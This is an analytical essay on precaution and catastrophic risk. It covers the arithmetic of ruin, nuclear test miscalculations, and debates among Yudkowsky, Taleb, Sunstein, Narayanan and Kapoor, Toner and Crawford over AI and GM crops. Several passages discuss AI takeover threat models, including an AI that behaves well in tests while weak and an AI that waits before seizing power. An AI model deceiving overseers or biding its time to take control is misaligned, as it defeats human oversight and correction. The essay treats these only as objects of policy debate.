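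Price (2023) argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency rooms already work this way, accepting many false alarms so that they miss few heart attacks. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a very crude ceiling on the acceptable risk from AI. Even a one-in-ten-million chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to an average of 800 deaths. Taking a danger seriously under Price's rule may mean only studying it. The rule also applies to the dangers of delay, since a technology that is held back might have stopped a pandemic.

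### The arithmetic of ruin

When Taleb's experimenter suffers a disaster, the loss can be subtracted from the gains of the other trials. Ruin also prevents all later trials, so the loss includes any gains they would have brought.

Small risks of ruin accumulate over repeated trials. If each trial carries a 1% chance of ruin, the chance of surviving 69 trials is about 50%, and the chance of surviving 100 is about 37% (0.99^100).

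Suppose the survivors learn enough from each trial to halve the risk of the next. If the first trial carries a 1% risk, the later ones carry 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, and their total never exceeds 2%. The chance of surviving the whole series, however long, is about 98%.

More generally, let *p*₁, *p*₂, *p*₃ and so on be the chance of ruin on each trial for those who have survived the earlier ones. The chance of surviving *n* trials is then

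(1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ).

This product is at most *e* raised to the power −(*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ) and at least 1 − (*p*₁ + … + *p*ₙ). If the sum of the risks grows without limit, the upper bound shrinks to zero and ruin is eventually certain. If the sum is finite, the risks after some point add up to less than 1, so the chance of surviving all of those later risks is above zero. A society that keeps taking risks forever therefore has a chance of surviving only if its risks have a finite sum and no single trial is certain to be fatal.

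Disaster can be certain eventually even if the risk falls with every trial. If the risk is 1% on the first trial, half of that on the second, a third of it on the third and so on, the sum of the risks grows without limit. But it grows so slowly that the chance of surviving a million trials is about 87%, and it would take nearly 10³⁰ trials for that chance to fall to a half. The theorem about endless series is therefore a poor guide to policy by itself, because what matters is the total risk over the period people care about. With one trial a year, a constant 1% risk gives about a 55% chance of disaster within 80 years.

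A record without disasters is limited evidence of safety. If each trial carried a 3% risk of destroying a society, the society would still have about a 5% chance of surviving a hundred trials. A hundred successes therefore can't rule out a risk that would probably destroy it during the next hundred. The record is also biased, because only societies that survive can look back on one. To reduce the risk quickly, people need near misses, partial failures or a good theory.

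Even physicists have misjudged repeated risks. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, describes the debate over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven, in New York State. Some people feared that it might produce "killer strangelets", hypothetical particles that would turn the Earth's matter into more of their own kind. One group of physicists calculated from the rate of exploding stars that a ten-year run carried at most a two-in-100-million chance of catastrophe. They also said it would be safe to run the collider for 500 million years, although a risk at that upper limit would make catastrophe more likely than not over that time.

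That would be 50 million ten-year runs. If the risk were as high as the physicists' limit allowed, the Earth's chance of surviving all of them would be about 37%, the same as for a hundred trials that each carried a 1% risk. Kent stressed that they had calculated an upper limit and that the true risk may have been zero. Most experts found the theoretical arguments against strangelets convincing. But he objected to calling the limit reassuring, since a risk that high would mean an expected 120 deaths. He argued that matching existing policy on radiation hazards would require the risk of catastrophe to be no more than about one in 10¹⁵ per year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

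### Two calculations about bombs

Physicists on the American atomic bomb project had faced a similar question in the 1940s. They considered whether a nuclear explosion could heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei, releasing energy that would ignite the surrounding air until the whole atmosphere burned. Bostrom calls the first atomic test, in July 1945, the first human-made existential risk. Scientists now know that the disaster was physically impossible, but the people in charge could act only on what they knew then.

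In August 1946, when the much more powerful hydrogen bomb was already under study, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller wrote up a full calculation of whether a nuclear bomb could ignite the atmosphere. A nuclear fire can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces more energy than it loses. Hot electrons lose energy as radiation, and air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating anything nearby. Where they lacked measurements, they chose the assumption most favourable to ignition. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature. At the closest point they did so by a factor of about 1.6, but no bomb then under consideration could make the air that hot. The physicists concluded that it was unreasonable to expect the fire to spread. They also admitted that their argument was complex and its experimental basis unsatisfactory,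 and asked for more work.

It is less clear how sure anyone thought they had to be. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, reportedly told the novelist Pearl Buck that he would have stopped the tests if the chance of global catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower. Kent found no basis for such a number in the 1946 analysis. Hans Bethe, a key figure in the theoretical work, told him through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. If Compton was serious about the threshold, he was willing to accept a risk equal to about 7,000 deaths on average in a world of 2.3 billion people.

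Eight years later, weapon designers at Los Alamos got a different calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954, in the Castle Bravo test, the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Nielsen recounts in *Which Future?* (2026) that the designers expected 6 megatons and got 15. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), 40% of the lithium in the bomb was the isotope lithium-6 and the rest was lithium-7. The designers had counted on the lithium-6 to produce tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuels fusion, and had treated the lithium-7 as inert, but it produced tritium too. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, and reached islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

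Nielsen is glad that the physicists made their mistake about lithium rather than nitrogen. He worries about other destructive possibilities latent in nature, an idea Bostrom developed as the "Vulnerable World Hypothesis".

The official history, *Castle Bravo: Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), denies that the yield was a total surprise. On 18 February 1954 the designers had told the safety planners that 15 megatons was possible, though they did not expect it. William Ogle, who commanded the scientific group, assumed an even higher limit and kept aircraft at a distance based on it, which may have saved lives. Kunkle and Ristvet also conclude that fallout would have reached the inhabited atolls even at the expected yield. A 7-megaton test that April produced a cloud nearly as large as Bravo's. The forecasters' mistake was to give too little weight to fallout from the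 stratosphere, and about 665 islanders received excessive doses of radiation.

Kunkle and Ristvet worked for the weapons laboratory and the Defense Department, but they cite a dated message. Their account makes the case more instructive because the planners had allowed for error in the yield, which they knew was uncertain, but had no such margin for the stratosphere, which they did not expect to cause trouble.

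The six-megaton prediction was a best guess, whereas the ignition study assumed the worst wherever the physicists were unsure, so these two cases don't show that half of all such calculations fail. But worst-case assumptions protect only against the uncertainties people have thought of, and the bomb designers had overlooked a whole reaction. Bravo also shows trial and error working, though islanders were harmed, because the public outcry contributed to the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere. If the physicists of 1946 had overlooked a reaction, there might have been nobody left to learn from the mistake.

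### Small numbers from fallible arguments

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, put the lesson into a formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(*X* given *A*). The full probability is

P(*X*) = P(*X* given *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* given not *A*) × P(not *A*).

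Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the argument contains a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of catastrophe if it does. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which is a thousand times the figure in the report. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the experts had made a mistake.

The chance of a flaw assumed in this example is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as papers in the leading journals. Hospital staff, who have every reason to be careful, get the dose wrong about 1 to 2% of the time. An argument can fail in its theory, model or arithmetic, so checking the arithmetic isn't enough. The best remedy is a second, independent argument for the same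 conclusion, because both arguments would then have to be wrong to leave the conclusion unsupported.

But the formula depends on the chance of catastrophe given a flawed argument, which is usually the hardest part to estimate. The figure of one in a thousand was only an illustration. If the chance were one in a billion, a flaw would hardly change the total risk. Anyone could use the formula against any new product, such as a sweetener, if they didn't also need some reason to think that a mistake would expose people to real danger.

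### Space probes and the Maginot Line

The physicists of 1946 could at least calculate where the energy would go. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), he argued that people must get AI's aims right on the "first critical try", the first time they operate a system that could kill everyone if its aims were wrong. After years of what he considered misreadings, he returned to the point in a 2026 essay. He suggested calling it the "irretrievability problem" because the term "one-shot" had caused so much confusion.

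Yudkowsky takes his examples from outside AI. One is NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had been working on Mars for six years when its battery began to fail. Its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio in case something needed fixing. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect the battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the program that pointed the antenna at Earth. The lander could no longer receive corrections, including one that would have fixed the antenna problem. Yudkowsky concludes that the means of correction can itself break, and that the lander had been out of reach all along.

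NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer in 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. Investigators thought the most likely cause was that propellant vapours had leaked past a valve during eleven months in space, collected in the fuel lines and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA had experience with earlier probes, an excellent understanding of the physics and test chambers on Earth, but no ground test had reproduced eleven months of weightlessness and vacuum.

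The Maginot Line was a chain of forts that France began building in 1929, drawing on the lessons of the First World War. French commanders left a gap at the Ardennes forest because they expected a German army to need at least three days to cross it, and probably a week, which would leave time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans got through faster, and France fell before its army could apply what it had learned.

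Yudkowsky uses the war to expose a fallacy of composition, the mistake of assuming that a whole must share the properties of its parts. A French general might have said that the war was not one-shot because the army would fight many battles and could afford to lose some. But the French state could not have recovered from losing the war. Likewise, the founders of a shoe company can redesign a shoe as often as they like, but they usually get only one chance with the company. AI developers can correct thousands of faults, and their project can still fail in a way that they cannot recover from.

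The examples have weaknesses. Some readers objected that more careful checking on Earth could have prevented the Viking error, and that the Maginot Line did what its builders intended by pushing the German attack towards Belgium. They blamed the defeat on the field army, which left the Ardennes weakly defended. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant this omission, and that high command had dismissed war games that revealed it. The loss of Mars Observer ended that mission, but NASA put another spacecraft into orbit around Mars in 1997. Yudkowsky agrees that NASA can try again after losing a probe, but says humanity could not try again after a failure with superintelligence.

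His most important claim is that developers can safely experiment only on systems that could not kill everyone if something went wrong, so their results always come from conditions that differ from the dangerous ones in at least that respect. A person's honesty with ten dollars is weak evidence of how they would behave with a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worth the risk. The citizens of a Greek city could not safely choose a dictator by how he had behaved as a boy, when he knew that adults were watching and could punish him. An AI that reasons well may also notice that it is too weak to win, and behave well for that reason.

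Yudkowsky agrees that people learn from experiments. He says that Mars Observer would have failed much sooner without the lessons of earlier probes, and he wrote in 2022 that people could gather all sorts of information from weaker AI systems. He asks whether they will learn enough. Paul Christiano and Joe Carlsmith, two researchers who replied to the 2022 list, emphasise how much developers can still learn from weaker systems.

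The definition of a safe test almost guarantees some gap between testing and dangerous use, but it doesn't determine how large the gap is, and people have crossed large gaps before. Apollo 11 landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after rehearsals that had covered nearly everything except the landing itself. Yudkowsky answers that good engineers attempt such things only when well-established theory gives them reason to expect success. In his example, an aerospace engineer asked to build a contagious virus that stops people from ageing would refuse, however careful her methods, because nobody knows what a working design would look like. He places AI closer to the virus than to the Moon landing, and compares its developers to medieval alchemists, who also had recipes that worked. His conclusion depends heavily on this comparison, because the space probes are evidence that a project can be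 irretrievable but not that people understand AI poorly.

### Does "one-shot" prove too much?

Some replies to the 2026 essay questioned the concept of a one-shot problem. One reader asked whether every threat of extinction would qualify. If an asteroid, global warming and a generation of genetically engineered psychopaths all count, the term may mean little more than that the stakes are high. Yudkowsky agreed that the asteroid was a one-shot problem. He thought global warming would be hard to reverse but was unlikely to kill everyone. He considered engineered humans an easier problem than AI, but one that could still become irretrievable.

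Another reader offered a sharper definition: a try is critical if making it is likely to prevent any further tries. By this definition, an asteroid mostly imposes a deadline. If astronomers spot it ten years before impact, engineers can send a mission to deflect it, see what happens and send another. A shield close to the Earth would be a critical try, because nobody could find out whether it worked until the asteroid arrived. Launching a superintelligence is a critical try if a failed one would stop people from building a better one, but not if the failure is milder, such as a system that cheats at its tasks but has no interest in power. Whether the launch is critical therefore depends largely on how likely a badly built AI is to seek control and be able to keep it.

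Another objection is that having a single try does not make failure likely. Both sides in a war for survival get one try, and usually one of them wins. Germany's attack through the Ardennes was as much a gamble as France's defence, and it succeeded. Several readers concluded that the real difficulty must come from something else, such as novelty or poor understanding. They are right that "one-shot" describes the consequences of a failure and not its probability. But the odds of war would not be reassuring here. A general may reasonably fight with a 50% chance of victory if the alternative is surrender, whereas people who haven't yet built a superintelligence can still choose not to build one.

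An AI that tried to seize power might also get only one attempt. If it failed, people could shut it down and guard against others, so a cautious system might wait, and a reckless one might reveal itself while it was still weak. That is a reason for hope, but people would have to stop every attempt, while only one would need to succeed for an AI to take over. One reader doubted that a failed takeover would lead to lasting protection, since other developers would keep building AI systems. If ten independent attempts each had a 10% chance of success, people would have only about a 35% chance of defeating them all. People would also learn the least beforehand from an AI that waited.

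The word "first" in "first critical try" can mislead for the same reason. If people safely launched one superintelligence, they would probably launch more, and each might be new in some important way. One reader pointed out that the risks would then have to fall fast enough for their sum to stay finite, as in the arithmetic of ruin. Early success might help, for instance if a trustworthy system helped make later ones safe, but the risks would continue unless people could stop taking them.

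Another reader argued that a worldwide ban or pause on advanced AI would itself be a one-shot project. Governments would have to enforce it nearly everywhere, and if a single secret programme built a superintelligence, they might get no chance to improve the rules. But governments could try again after some failures of a ban, whereas a failure with superintelligence might leave no second chance. Inspectors may catch a violation in time, or a treaty may collapse before anyone has built the dangerous system. A ban that held could also bring about the permanent stagnation that Bostrom counts as a catastrophe, though later generations could lift it unless the authority enforcing it had become too powerful to remove.

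## Positions that reserve precaution for irreversible harm

Several writers accept most of Wildavsky's case for trial and error but would forbid, or at least delay, any trial that could make further trials impossible. They disagree about where this exception begins. Taleb, whose argument for small experiments works only when losses are capped, gave the most formal answer with four co-authors in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (Taleb, Read and colleagues, 2014). They reserve the precautionary principle for harm that is both systemic, meaning that it spreads through a whole system instead of staying where it started, and irreversible. Their examples include the extinction of humanity or of all life on the planet.

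### Harm that spreads

Everywhere else, Taleb and colleagues want ordinary risk management, weighing costs against benefits. They write that progress has always come from bottom-up tinkering in which mistakes stay limited, because people can learn from a local failure. Critics often object that nobody could cross a road under a precautionary principle. Taleb and colleagues answer that a pedestrian's fatal mistake does not spread and may even make other pedestrians more careful.

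Taleb and colleagues apply the precautionary principle only where a harm is systemic in reach and its statistical distribution has fat tails. In those cases, they hold that whoever proposes an action must show with near-certainty that it is safe. A quantity has thin tails if no single case can make up much of the total. For example, no adult weighs as much as ten average adults, and no single day accounts for 99% of a year's heart attacks. With fat tails, one case can outweigh all the others, as one person's fortune can exceed the combined wealth of the poorest two billion people. Connections between the parts of a system produce fat tails. By 2008, banks depended on one another so much that their losses spread around the world. The two preceding decades of calm had misled anyone relying on past data.

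Scale matters too, because damage usually grows faster than its cause. A person who falls ten metres suffers far more than ten times the injury of a one-metre fall. The group therefore leaves small amounts of nuclear power to cost-benefit analysis, since experts have studied the dangers at length and an accident stays fairly local, but would apply the precautionary principle to large amounts. It would also apply the principle to genetically modified crops, but not to vaccines or limited use of antibiotics.

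The group treats harm within the exception as infinite because it is permanent. Any probability above zero multiplied by infinity is still infinite, so no finite benefit can outweigh the risk. On this view, doubt is a reason for more caution. For example, someone who distrusts climate models should worry more about emissions, because greater uncertainty makes both very good and very bad outcomes more likely, and a very good outcome cannot compensate for ruin.

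However, if ruin counts as an infinite loss, a one-in-a-billion chance of it and a one-in-two chance both produce an infinite expected loss, so the formula cannot rank them. Suppose a new method of making vaccines had a minute chance of causing a global disaster and a much larger chance of preventing one. Using it and refusing it would both carry infinite expected losses. Comparing the two chances of survival would settle the matter, but the group wants to exclude that kind of weighing. The group's practical advice is to prefer removing a danger to adding a new intervention against it, which avoids some of these conflicts. People can stop an activity, or put barriers between the parts of a system so that shocks don't spread. That advice helps less against a danger that nobody is causing, such as an asteroid.

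### When every option carries a risk

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2003) raised this kind of difficulty for strong precaution in general. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, he rejected the strong version of the principle because "it leads in no directions at all". A rule against every step that might do harm forbids releasing a new crop, which might damage health, but it also forbids banning the crop, which might deprive poor people of cheap food, and it forbids doing nothing. Taleb and colleagues reply that Sunstein fails to distinguish local harm from global ruin. Their reply works for most decisions, since few carry a risk of ruin on any side, but the vaccine example shows that it doesn't work for all.

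In a 2006 article, "Irreversible and Catastrophic", Sunstein looked for narrower precautionary principles that would apply to those two kinds of harm. Irreversibility is hard to use as a test because, as Sunstein (2010) points out in *Irreversibility*, time runs only one way, so any loss is in a sense irreversible. He finds two more useful meanings. Under the first, a precaution may be valuable because it keeps options open until people know more. Under the second, a loss may be irreversible because the thing lost is unique. A regulator using the first meaning may only want a delay, while one using the second may want to prevent the loss at almost any time and for much longer.

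For catastrophes, Sunstein considers a rule called maximin, under which people choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates it with a choice between two gambles. One pays $100 or gets you shot, and the other pays $50 or gets you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the second looks wiser. Gardiner, who adapted the idea from John Rawls, recommends maximin when people have no reliable probabilities, face an outcome they could hardly accept, and care little about the extra gains they would give up. The threat must also be realistic, in his view.

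Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, accepts that people sometimes know the possible outcomes but have no basis for assigning probabilities to them, a situation called Knightian uncertainty. He thinks this is rare in regulation, but he doubts that anyone could justify a figure for the chance that AI will do horrific harm within fifty years. He objects to maximin because people usually care a great deal about the gains, and removing the worst-case scenarios for AI would also remove extraordinary benefits to health, safety and income. He adds that a society facing a thousand conceivable catastrophes could spend everything preventing a few of them and have nothing left for a very bad hazard with a 90% chance of happening.

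He therefore asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Suppose allowing a technology, rather than banning it, could bring a net gain of $2 billion a year at best or a net loss of $10 million at worst. Maximin requires a ban, which would be foolish if the country could easily absorb the loss. If the best case were a gain of $10 million and the worst case were the loss of the country, a ban would be sensible even if the probabilities were unknown.

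Sunstein's questions are easy to answer when either the possible loss or the possible gain is small, but with AI both are enormous. He admits that no simple rule will do in the hardest cases and that people have to use judgement. He thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the odds of a genuine catastrophe are unknown and it would be imprudent to wait and learn, even if society ends up taking too many precautions. An article in Lawfare makes a stronger claim, that AI is a prime example of a technology that warrants a maximin approach.

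### Resilience without probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also think nobody can put a meaningful probability on an AI catastrophe, but they reject policies built around the danger of losing control of a superintelligence. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they describe AI as "normal technology", comparable to electricity or the internet. They expect it to transform society over decades while remaining a tool that people control. They argue that policies designed to prevent a loss of control would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal.

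Narayanan and Kapoor discuss catastrophic misalignment through the paperclip maximiser, a hypothetical AI that is told to make paperclips and takes over the world's resources to make more of them. They think a system that took its orders so literally would never gain that much power, because organisations give a system important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as fast as possible broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. An AI might behave well in tests and badly once it had power, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard such deception as an engineering problem. Developers can inspect a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards outside the system itself.

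They call the risk "speculative" because the argument for it rests on assumptions that may or may not be true and that research could test. They don't mean that the risk is zero. Their account of how organisations come to trust a system depends on the assumption that good behaviour at low stakes carries over to high stakes, which Yudkowsky disputes with the example of the ten dollars and the billion.

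Narayanan and Kapoor also object more generally to relying on probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards in the deck. Forecasters of AI catastrophe have neither similar past events nor a precise model, so they can only report personal judgements, which often differ by factors of ten or more. The other terms in an expected-value calculation are just as uncertain, because nobody can reliably measure the benefits that a restriction would prevent, or even be sure that the restriction would lower the risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue on political grounds that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

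Narayanan and Kapoor think a compromise between the two camps will usually fail because the camps need opposite policies. Nonproliferation, meaning limits on who can obtain powerful AI, might help contain a superintelligence. But it would also concentrate the market in a few companies and leave many products dependent on the same models, so that one flaw could expose all of them. They compare this to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Releasing models openly helps researchers and defenders, but it could also release something that nobody can control. A compromise might neither contain a superintelligence nor protect society from a monopoly.

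The essay first recommends measures that would be useful whichever camp is right. These include transparency rules, early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, more technical expertise in government, and repairing institutions such as the free press. Narayanan and Kapoor call the overall strategy resilience, meaning acting before harm occurs so that society can limit the damage. Wildavsky would have called much of this anticipation.

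They also cautiously recommend measures that they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control. These include promoting competition through open models and spreading authority among several regulators. They want governments to be ready to change course if AI develops unexpectedly. This is the weakest part of their position, because they want policies that are at least harmless if the assumptions behind them prove wrong, and they acknowledge that open release may fail that test. Governments also can't fully reverse an open release, because nobody can recall a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, once people have downloaded them.

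The recommendation also depends on a judgement about how likely takeover is, though it states no probability. Few people would accept a weaker defence against takeover in exchange for more competition if they thought the chance of takeover was 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor present their forecast as the median outcome, but the median can be mild even when one outcome in ten is a disaster, and advocates of precaution worry about those disasters.

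### Control as a danger in itself

Helen Toner shares much of their distrust of central control but takes the danger of AI takeover more seriously. She borrows her terms from Virginia Postrel's 1998 book *The Future and Its Enemies*, which uses "dynamism" for a world of constant creation, discovery and competition, and "stasis" for an engineered world that values stability and control. The division cuts across left and right. The opponents of free trade Postrel described, for instance, included conservatives worried about sovereignty and progressives worried about social justice.

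Toner sees a stasist tendency in several proposals popular in AI safety, though she does not think the field is inherently stasist. People in the field long assumed that it would be better to have fewer leading AI projects, perhaps only one. In 2023 many of them treated licences for training the most advanced models as the obvious policy. Toner helped run two workshops on licensing that August and concluded that it wasn't feasible, at least then. Her least favourite paper on existential risk is Bostrom's "Vulnerable World Hypothesis", which compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. A black ball is an invention that destroys civilisation by default, and Bostrom argues that society would need real-time worldwide surveillance to survive one.

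When people ask Toner what she would do instead about black balls, she answers that if they exist, humanity is probably doomed anyway. But many dangerous inventions may be grey, meaning that the damage depends on how society handles them, and she thinks it would be a mistake to treat all of these as black. That is a good reason not to build a surveillance state because of a thought experiment. But her answer about truly black balls gives up on the kind of harm that precaution is meant to prevent.

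Toner does not conclude that AI should develop unchecked. Postrel's book assumes, without discussing it directly, that people take part in dynamism, and Toner makes this assumption explicit. She would not call a world dynamic if AI systems ran a thriving, inventive economy while humans were dead or powerless, or if a few people used AI to seize power and keep it. A takeover could therefore end dynamism, but so could a defence against takeover that put all power in one place. By this standard, a government that controlled all AI for ever might prevent extinction but could still end dynamism.

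Toner says she doesn't really have solutions. She favours transparency, outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, which help people act on their own knowledge and criticise one another. She also likes open models, but wants some "precautionary friction" before the most advanced ones are openly released. This exception is narrower than a licensing system and applies to open release, which can't be undone.

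### Safety as something people build

Jason Crawford approaches the exception as a believer in progress who thinks other believers have been too dismissive of danger. In "Towards a philosophy of safety" (2022), which appears in The Roots of Progress' *What happened to the idea of progress?*, he treats safety as one of the dimensions along which technology improves, like speed or cost. Pressure valves made steam engines safer, for example, as antiseptics did for surgery. People sometimes have to trade safety against something else, but a new invention can improve both. Electric light was brighter than gas and less likely to start a fire.

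Crawford agrees with Wildavsky that people made most past technologies safe by learning from accidents. In The Roots of Progress' *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, he calls this method reliable and says its only problem was that people had to die first. X-ray technicians, for example, lost their hands to radiation before anyone introduced shielding. He wants more foresight now, because technology has become more powerful and because people in a safer world can reasonably demand more of anything new. He calls his attitude "solutionism", which means looking for risks in order to solve them. He contrasts it with the attitudes of optimists, who tend to ignore risks, and pessimists, who tend to use them as arguments for stopping. He also makes a tactical argument that if people who favour technology offer no plan for making AI safe, worried voters will adopt somebody else's plan.

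He makes an exception for narrow or temporary bans. He would accept a narrow ban on experiments that try to make pathogens more dangerous, because the risks are large and obvious and biology can advance without such experiments. His model for a temporary ban is the pause before the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Scientists voluntarily stopped certain experiments for about eight months while they organised the conference, so that they could agree on safety procedures first. He also favours developing protective technologies before the dangerous ones they guard against.

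In the discussion of an earlier version of his 2022 essay, *Draft for comment*, Crawford wrote that he largely agreed with Wildavsky's approach, except that nobody can learn or recover from an existential mistake. The worse the risk, he added, the more people need to analyze and plan carefully in advance. But he thinks foresight has limits, beyond which it turns into prophecy, and he does not explain what to do when a possible catastrophe lies beyond them. The length of a temporary halt is another difficulty. The scientists at Asilomar could work out suitable procedures within months, but a halt on superintelligence might last decades if it had to continue until somebody knew how to control a superintelligence, and Crawford opposes a general slowdown.

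### The test of genetically modified crops

All these positions require someone to decide in advance which technologies call for precaution. Taleb and colleagues think this can be done without calculating probabilities. They argue that scientists can examine how a system's parts connect and work out whether harm could spread through all of it, even if they can't tell what the harm would be. Their main example was genetically modified crops, so the dispute over those crops is also a test of their method.

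Taleb and colleagues object to genetically modified crops on ecological and medical grounds. Modified plants can cross with wild relatives, and nobody can then undo the mixing. Modified maize also reaches nearly everyone, because food companies turn it into syrup, oil and starch. By 2014, genetically modified varieties made up almost 90% of American maize and 94% of soybeans. In traditional breeding, they argue, changes begin locally and a harmful one dies out before it spreads. An engineer who moves a gene from a fish to a tomato skips this long selection process, and farmers may then plant the result over huge areas. The potato famine in nineteenth-century Ireland showed that a single disease can devastate a uniform crop.

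Biologists and other critics attacked the classification more than the mathematics. A reviewer for The NESS (2014), a sceptics' blog, considered the argument mathematically rigorous but too absolute, and naive about biology. The Parrott Lab, a plant research group at the University of Georgia, replied that no plant species grows everywhere on Earth. Breeders must adapt each variety to local soil, temperature and length of day, which takes many more genes than plants are known to pass to one another. The lab knew of no mechanism that could transfer enough genes for one crop to take over the world's farmland, and saw no reason why a modified plant would be more likely to do so than a conventional one.

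Tagliabue (2015), in *The nonsensical GMO pseudo-category and a precautionary rabbit hole*, argued that "GMO" was not a coherent category. Breeders have long used radiation and chemicals to produce random mutations, and have sold the resulting plants without the same scrutiny. Farmers can buy maize that tolerates one herbicide because engineers inserted a gene, or maize that tolerates another because of an induced mutation. The group's rule would treat only the first as a possible threat to all life. Tagliabue also denied that genetic engineering implies uniform fields, because breeders cross each new trait into tens or hundreds of local varieties.

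Taleb's group answered on its project page that by "GMO" it meant only transgenic organisms, which receive genes by direct transfer, and that these posed a distinct class of risk. This clarifies the category but does not explain why the method of changing a plant should matter more than the trait it acquires or the area it covers, even though the group's own theory is about how far harm can spread.

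The group also has a reply to biologists, which it calls the "carpenter fallacy". It argues that to understand a gambler's risk of ruin at roulette, people ask a probability expert, not a carpenter. Gelman (2015), a statistician generally sympathetic to Taleb's outlook, liked this reply. But a probability expert can only work out what happens if the wheel has a fatal slot. Finding out whether it has one requires examining the wheel, which for crops means asking people who understand plants.

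Later evidence has mostly supported the critics. In 2016 a committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed about two decades of commercial planting and found no substantiated evidence that the modified foods on sale were riskier to health than conventional ones. Disease patterns in North America, where people had eaten these foods since the 1990s, did not differ from those in western Europe in ways that suggested the foods were harmful. Genes had spread from modified crops to wild relatives, but the committee knew of no case in which this had harmed the environment. It did find that weeds and insects had evolved resistance to the crops' defences, which had become a serious problem for farmers, and it warned that long-term environmental changes were hard to assess. By 2024 Sunstein thought modified crops looked "badly out of date" as an example of a case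 for maximin.

Taleb and colleagues reject arguments from a clean record, and they are right that the record alone is weak evidence. Thirty years of planting genetically modified crops on a large scale cannot rule out a 1% annual risk of global ruin, because even at that risk the world would have had about a 74% chance of surviving that long. But scientists have also observed what happens when modified genes escape and when pests adapt. The group predicted that harm could not stay local, yet the problems scientists found developed over years and varied by region, which gave farmers time to respond. These observations are evidence about how the system is connected, which the group said should decide the matter.

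Much of this evidence exists only because farmers planted the crops on a large scale, which the group's rule would have severely limited. Field trials and better knowledge of plant biology could have supplied some of it more safely, but courts have also restricted trials on precautionary grounds. The Philippine Supreme Court stopped field trials of an insect-resistant aubergine in December 2015, then set aside its ruling the following July because the trials had already ended. A regulator who required near-certainty before allowing even small trials would have had no good way to discover that the crops did not belong in the exception. But if they had belonged there, planting them widely to find out would have been disastrous.

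## What too much and too little caution have cost

Societies have sometimes given up a technology out of caution, and people have died for lack of it. In other cases, people have kept using a dangerous product for decades after someone warned them. Researchers have tried to count the losses on both sides, but every count depends on an estimate of what would have happened otherwise, and those estimates vary widely in quality.

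### Closing reactors

In March 2011 a tsunami cut off power to the reactor cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, and several of the cores melted. Within fourteen months, every nuclear plant in the country had stopped. Nuclear power had supplied about 30% of Japan's electricity. Power companies replaced it mostly with imported fossil fuels, and the price of electricity rose by as much as 38% in some regions.

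Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2021), in *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production*, used monthly data from Japan's 21 largest cities from 2007 to 2014 to study whether the higher electricity prices killed people. Prices rose most in the regions that had depended most on nuclear power, and they rose at different times because the government had to approve each increase. The researchers could therefore separate the effect of prices from the effects of nationwide events. Households used less electricity after an increase, especially in winter, and very cold weather then killed more people than before. The study estimates at least 1,280 extra deaths in these cities between 2011 and 2014. The cities hold 28% of the population, so the national total would be over 4,500 if the rest of the country responded in the same way.

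For comparison, the study cites a projection that radiation from the accident will eventually kill about 130 people. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*, a 2019 version of the study, concluded that stopping nuclear production had contributed to more deaths than the accident. But closing the other reactors could only prevent another accident, so the deaths from cold should be weighed against the chance of a second accident and the harm it would have done. The figure of 130 also leaves out deaths from the evacuation. Japanese authorities attribute more than 2,000 deaths in Fukushima prefecture, many among elderly evacuees, to the hardships that followed the disaster. Some analysts blame these deaths on the accident, and others on an evacuation they consider too large and too long.

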